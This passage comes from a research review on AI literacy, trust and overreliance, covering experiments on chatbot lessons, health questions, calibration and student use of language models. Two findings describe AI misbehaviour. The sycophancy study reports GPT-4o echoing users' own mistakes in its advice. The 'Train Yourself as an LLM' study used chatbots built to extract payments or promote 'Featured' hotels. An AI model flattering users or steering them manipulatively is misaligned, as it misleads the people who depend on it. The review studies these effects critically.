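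This gives some support to Lau and colleagues' theory, because knowledge about the system seems to have changed how people responded to a flaw in the text. But noticing contradictions could not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because Chen and colleagues made both contradictory equally often. As with the balanced source links in Lau and colleagues' task, the benefit may be larger in ordinary use.

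Both this lesson and the Estonian one explained how models produce text, but only the Estonian one was followed by a clear rise in ignored advice, possibly because it warned students about ChatGPT's mistakes in maths and logic just before they did maths puzzles. General wariness may come more from lists of errors than from knowing how the system works.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group of participants played the role of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the responses that a reward system would prefer, with a score tracking their performance. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants, all US adults, then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money without giving a reason,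 and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" options.

The outcome was again behaviour, measured by whether people paid or chose a promoted hotel. The lesson lowered the odds of doing so by 42%, which means that if half of the people without the lesson did so, about 37% of those with it would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 66% reduction to almost none. Self-reported trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the lesson changed behaviour without a matching change in reported trust.

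It is less clear whether the lesson made people more discerning. Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for a real charity. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the lesson had changed who refused. The lesson also covered emotional appeals and other methods of persuasion, so people may have resisted because they recognised a sales technique, regardless of what they had learned about how developers train models.

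### Choosing what to ask and how to ask it

Knowledge of chatbots might also help people decide when to consult one. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested lessons on when to consult ChatGPT about health. The 592 Australian adults in the analysis had all used ChatGPT, and none had a university education. The researchers randomly assigned them to a short animation, a set of images with the same messages, or an infographic on healthy eating.

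| | Animation | Images | Healthy eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Would ask a higher-risk question (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Would ask a lower-risk question (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

Higher-risk questions asked for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take a certain drug for gout, and lower-risk ones asked for general information, such as what gout is. The lessons made people less willing to ask the higher-risk questions but not the lower-risk ones, even though trust in ChatGPT fell overall. This effect was more selective than the pattern in Estonia. But the lessons had told people which kinds of question to avoid, so their answers may show that they remembered the instructions.

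The study tested people's knowledge and asked them to report their trust and intentions, but it didn't measure their behaviour. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't do what they intend. Participants saw no answers from ChatGPT during the study, so it cannot show whether the lessons would help people spot a wrong one. Ayre and colleagues also note that such lessons go out of date quickly. For instance, ChatGPT can now draw on real sources, which removes some of the weaknesses the lessons described.

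The wording of a question can also affect the answer. If the tenant writes "It's sixty days, isn't it?", the chatbot may agree with her even if she is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether people can learn to prevent this. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it.

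The model's advice often repeated people's mistakes. For each additional item in a person's first ranking that the experts had left out, the advice contained 0.26 more such items on average. The more of a person's mistakes the advice repeated, the worse the final ranking was.

All participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second lesson, the model was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the same positions as the person had (odds ratio 0.26, p = .010). However, it repeated just as many of those items, and the lesson did not reliably improve people's final rankings.

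These outcomes are behavioural because they come from recorded conversations and submitted rankings, but the first two describe the model's replies, not people's decisions. Koyuturk and colleagues write that the lesson improved the AI's advice, but they show only that the advice copied people's rankings less closely. Because both groups had learned about sycophancy, the experiment cannot show whether knowing about it helps. It compares two sets of advice on prompting, and people's own errors still appeared in the answers they received with the better-targeted set.

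## AI knowledge and overestimating one's own performance

Knowing more about AI could help people notice when its answers are wrong, but it could also make them too sure of themselves. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later published in a 2026 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*) reports some evidence of overconfidence. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated their scores, and the overestimates were slightly larger among those who rated their own technical knowledge of AI highly. The researchers did not test what participants knew about AI or measure their motivation to understand it.

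### Doing well and knowing how well one has done

Suppose three people each answer 20 questions with a chatbot's help, and each gets 14 right. They then recheck as many answers as they think they got wrong, and rechecking always corrects an error.

| What the person knows | Own estimate | Answers rechecked | Errors found | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many answers are wrong, and roughly which | 14 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
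| How many are wrong, but not which | 14 | 6 | 1.8 on average | 15.8 |
| Neither, and thinks nearly all are right | 19 | 1 | 0.3 on average | 14.3 |

All three did equally well at first, but they differ in calibration, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) defines as how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. People can judge how much to check if they have a good estimate of how many answers are right, and where to start if they have a sense of which ones are likely to be wrong. Overestimation can also make a worthwhile check look like a waste of time, as it did for the tenant who believed the chatbot was right 98% of the time.

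### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, 246 US adults solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. For each problem, they had to send at least one prompt to GPT-4o, which was available beside the questions. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, the researchers repeated the task with 245 people using ChatGPT and 207 working without AI, and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. The researchers could compare these self-reported estimates with the scores, which measure behaviour.

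| | Score (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT users scored about 3.5 points higher than people without AI, who averaged 9.45 in an earlier study that used the same problems. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. Participants in Study 1 estimated their own scores at 16.50 on average, although none of them scored above 16.

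The headline of Aalto University's news item, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is stronger than the data support. In Study 2, people without AI overestimated their scores by about as much as people with it. ChatGPT users had less room to overestimate because their scores were already closer to the limit of 20, but a statistical model that allowed for this also showed no reliable difference. In Study 1, the model did show more overestimation with ChatGPT, but the people without AI came from a separate study.

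Even in Study 2, the people who remained in the two groups after exclusions may have differed in how seriously they took the task. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited for the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited for the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

People don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they did better than they had predicted. The gap was 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 to 0.68 in the four other groups, but the differences between groups were not reliable. Predicting a test score may make people more modest than judging answers they have already given.

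Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether people knew which of their answers were right. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of .50 means the person was generally no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The average was .62 with ChatGPT in both studies and .61 without AI.

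That is only slightly useful for deciding what to check. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Someone with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones would then find about 3.2 errors by rechecking the seven answers she felt least sure of, compared with about 2.5 by rechecking seven at random.

Much of the overestimate may have come from participants overestimating ChatGPT. After working on the problems, participants in Study 1 guessed, on average, that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 alone, about four more than it did, and that they would have solved 11.6 without it. A few impossible answers above 20 seem to have affected the average guess about ChatGPT, but it was just as high in groups with no sign of such answers. Knowing more about what ChatGPT gets wrong might therefore have helped people estimate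 their own scores more accurately.

### Self-rated AI literacy

At the end of the task, ChatGPT users rated themselves on 31 statements about AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The table shows how these ratings correlate with the other results. Correlations of at least .13 in either direction are statistically reliable.

| | Score | Own estimate | Overestimate | Average confidence | AUC |
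|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding, Study 1 | −.06 | .17 | .21 | .13 | −.10 |
| Technical understanding, Study 2 | −.04 | .18 | .20 | .21 | −.21 |
| Critical appraisal, Study 1 | .06 | .14 | .10 | .25 | .03 |
| Critical appraisal, Study 2 | .08 | .21 | .14 | .14 | −.12 |
| Practical application, Study 1 | .06 | .10 | .05 | .24 | .05 |
| Practical application, Study 2 | .12 | .19 | .09 | .22 | −.15 |

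People who rated their technical understanding highly expected better scores but did not get them. In Study 2, their confidence was also less useful for telling which answers were right. The effect on estimates is small. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would be expected to overestimate their score by about 4.3 questions, compared with about 2.7 for someone one standard deviation below average. Both overestimates are large, so most of the error has little to do with AI literacy.

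Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies found a correlation, mainly for one of the three parts of AI literacy, but they cannot show that learning about AI made anyone overconfident.

### Why knowledge and overconfidence might go together

Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that familiarity with AI strengthens people's usual tendency to think they are better than average. People may also mistake familiarity for understanding. Koch argues that it is hard to tell whether one has understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. In *Explaining Too Much*, an experiment with 559 people on similar problems, a summary of the model's reasoning raised trust without improving performance. But fluent text could explain the correlation with literacy only if it misled technically minded people more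 than others. Perhaps someone who knows that a model predicts the next word feels equipped to spot its mistakes, although knowing this is little help in judging whether it has solved a particular logic problem.

The correlation could also come from the way people rate themselves. Someone who rates her AI knowledge generously may rate her test results generously too. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate it, and in the studies that Verí pooled, self-rated literacy was almost unrelated to tested literacy. The simplest way to check this would have been to give the questionnaire to the people without AI as well, but the researchers did not collect those ratings. If people in that group who claimed technical knowledge had also overestimated their scores, ChatGPT use could not have been the explanation.

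A general tendency to rate oneself generously probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should affect all three parts of the questionnaire similarly. Overestimation was more closely related to technical understanding than to practical application. The difference was about 2.7 standard errors in Study 1 and 2.5 in Study 2. However, technical knowledge may be the easiest kind to exaggerate, since people find out fairly quickly if they cannot use a chatbot.

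Heavier use of AI might also explain the link between AI knowledge and overestimation. Regular users may have seen many good answers and noticed few errors, and so expect other answers to be good too. The study offers little support for this, because practical application, the part of the questionnaire closest to everyday use, had the weakest link with overestimation. However, practical application is only a rough measure of how often people use AI.

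The researchers attribute overestimation in general to people not reflecting on what ChatGPT told them. About 59% of participants in Study 1 described relying on it heavily, in some cases "blindly". Aalto University reports that users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, but the 246 participants, who each answered 20 questions, sent 11,944 prompts, an average of 2.4 per question. The discrepancy may be because a minority sent many prompts or because people pasted questions in pieces. Welsch proposes that requiring several prompts could improve self-assessment, but neither study varied the number of prompts.

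None of this shows that wanting to understand AI makes people overconfident, since curiosity about AI and knowledge of it don't always go together. Under Chaiken's theory, people who already feel they understand a system have less reason to investigate it, which is one reason to expect curiosity and knowledge to differ. But curious people may gradually acquire the knowledge and the confidence that comes with it. To find out, researchers would have to measure motivation, tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge in the same people.

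### How students use AI and how much

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, looked at AI literacy and motivational beliefs together. He surveyed 382 students at a US university about their use of language models in general, without testing a particular model or observing anyone's writing. He sorted them by the kind of use they agreed with most:

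- Strategic (34.3%): deliberate use, with fact-checking
- Instrumental (30.9%): limited jobs such as rephrasing sentences
- Dialogic (30.4%): developing text with AI over several rounds
- Dependent (4.5%): handing over the writing with little review

The odds ratios below show how the odds of being in each of the other groups, rather than the Strategic group, change with one extra point on a seven-point scale.

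| | Instrumental | Dialogic | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Prior exposure to AI | 2.89 | 3.29 | 6.83 |
| Motivational beliefs | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.07 |

Students who reported more AI literacy were more likely to be Strategic users, while students with more AI experience were less likely to be. This is a reason to treat knowledge and heavy use separately when explaining overconfidence. However, the figures for the Dependent group come from only 17 students.

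The literacy effect is also smaller than it looks. The literacy score seems to be the average of a knowledge score and the exposure score, because its mean (4.48) is midway between their means (4.92 and 4.03). If so, one extra point of knowledge raises the literacy score by half a point. The odds ratio for Dependent use would then be √0.11 = 0.33 per point of knowledge, a threefold reduction rather than the tenfold one Hossain reports. The odds ratio for exposure, with knowledge held constant, would fall from 6.83 to 6.83 × 0.33 = 2.3.

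Some of the remaining link may come from overlap between the questions. Students report whether they can detect errors and bias in AI content on the literacy questionnaire, and whether they verify facts in AI text on the Strategic scale. A student who thinks of herself as careful will probably agree with both. Hossain writes that "actual AI skills" determine the type of use, but he measured only students' self-reported skills.

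Motivational beliefs were the strongest predictor of how much students used AI, with a standardised coefficient of .63, compared with .31 for exposure and −.03 for literacy. Hossain concludes that literacy determines how students rely on AI and beliefs determine how much. But beliefs also predicted which group students belonged to, as the table shows, so they are related to how students rely on AI as well. He measured the amount of use by averaging responses to all 20 statements about use, including those about verifying AI text, so checking AI text raises a student's "reliance" score.

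These beliefs are also quite different from motivation to understand AI. The questionnaire asks whether students enjoy AI, find it useful and expect it to improve their academic performance, and all three may be true of a student who isn't curious about how AI works.

The interviews suggest that students can learn to be careful by encountering AI errors. All 14 interviewees had come across invented citations, and they had mostly taught themselves to check by trial and error. One engineering student described going back to his textbook and almost trying to disprove the AI's answer. In the survey, greater exposure went with less Strategic use, so finding an error may matter more than the number of hours spent with a chatbot.

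### Less bad advice taken, and some good advice lost

A programming experiment gives a more favourable picture of AI literacy. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) found that AI-literate people took less advice from a generative AI system, especially when the advice was bad. This behavioural evidence suggests that literacy goes with less overreliance. But these people also took less of the good advice, so some of their caution was underreliance. They may also have been better programmers, which would have helped them recognise bad code whatever they knew about AI.

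The result doesn't contradict Fernandes and colleagues, because a programmer can reject more bad suggestions than her colleagues and still think her finished program has fewer bugs than it does.

The study protocol *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* explains how understanding the system might help. Suppose a coding assistant cannot see a data file and guesses its column names. The code fails because the assistant lacked information, but a user who doesn't know this may decide that the assistant is incompetent and ignore its next suggestion, even if it is good. The researchers predicted that AI-literate people would reject more bad advice and afterwards be more willing to accept good advice. The information systems journal BISE lists the study on its *Registered Reports* page among those whose methods reviewers approved before data collection.

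The protocol also suggests why earlier experiments seemed to show the opposite. In one, people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. In another, explanations raised the median weight of advice by about 31 points. The AI's advice was mostly good in both experiments, so following it more often was usually sensible, and neither experiment could show much about what people would do with bad advice.

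People can misuse AI advice by overestimating either themselves or the AI. Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In studies by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users overrated the answers they had produced with the AI. A tenant who overrates her knowledge of rent law may dismiss a correct notice period from a chatbot, but if she overrates the chatbot, she may send her landlord a wrong one.
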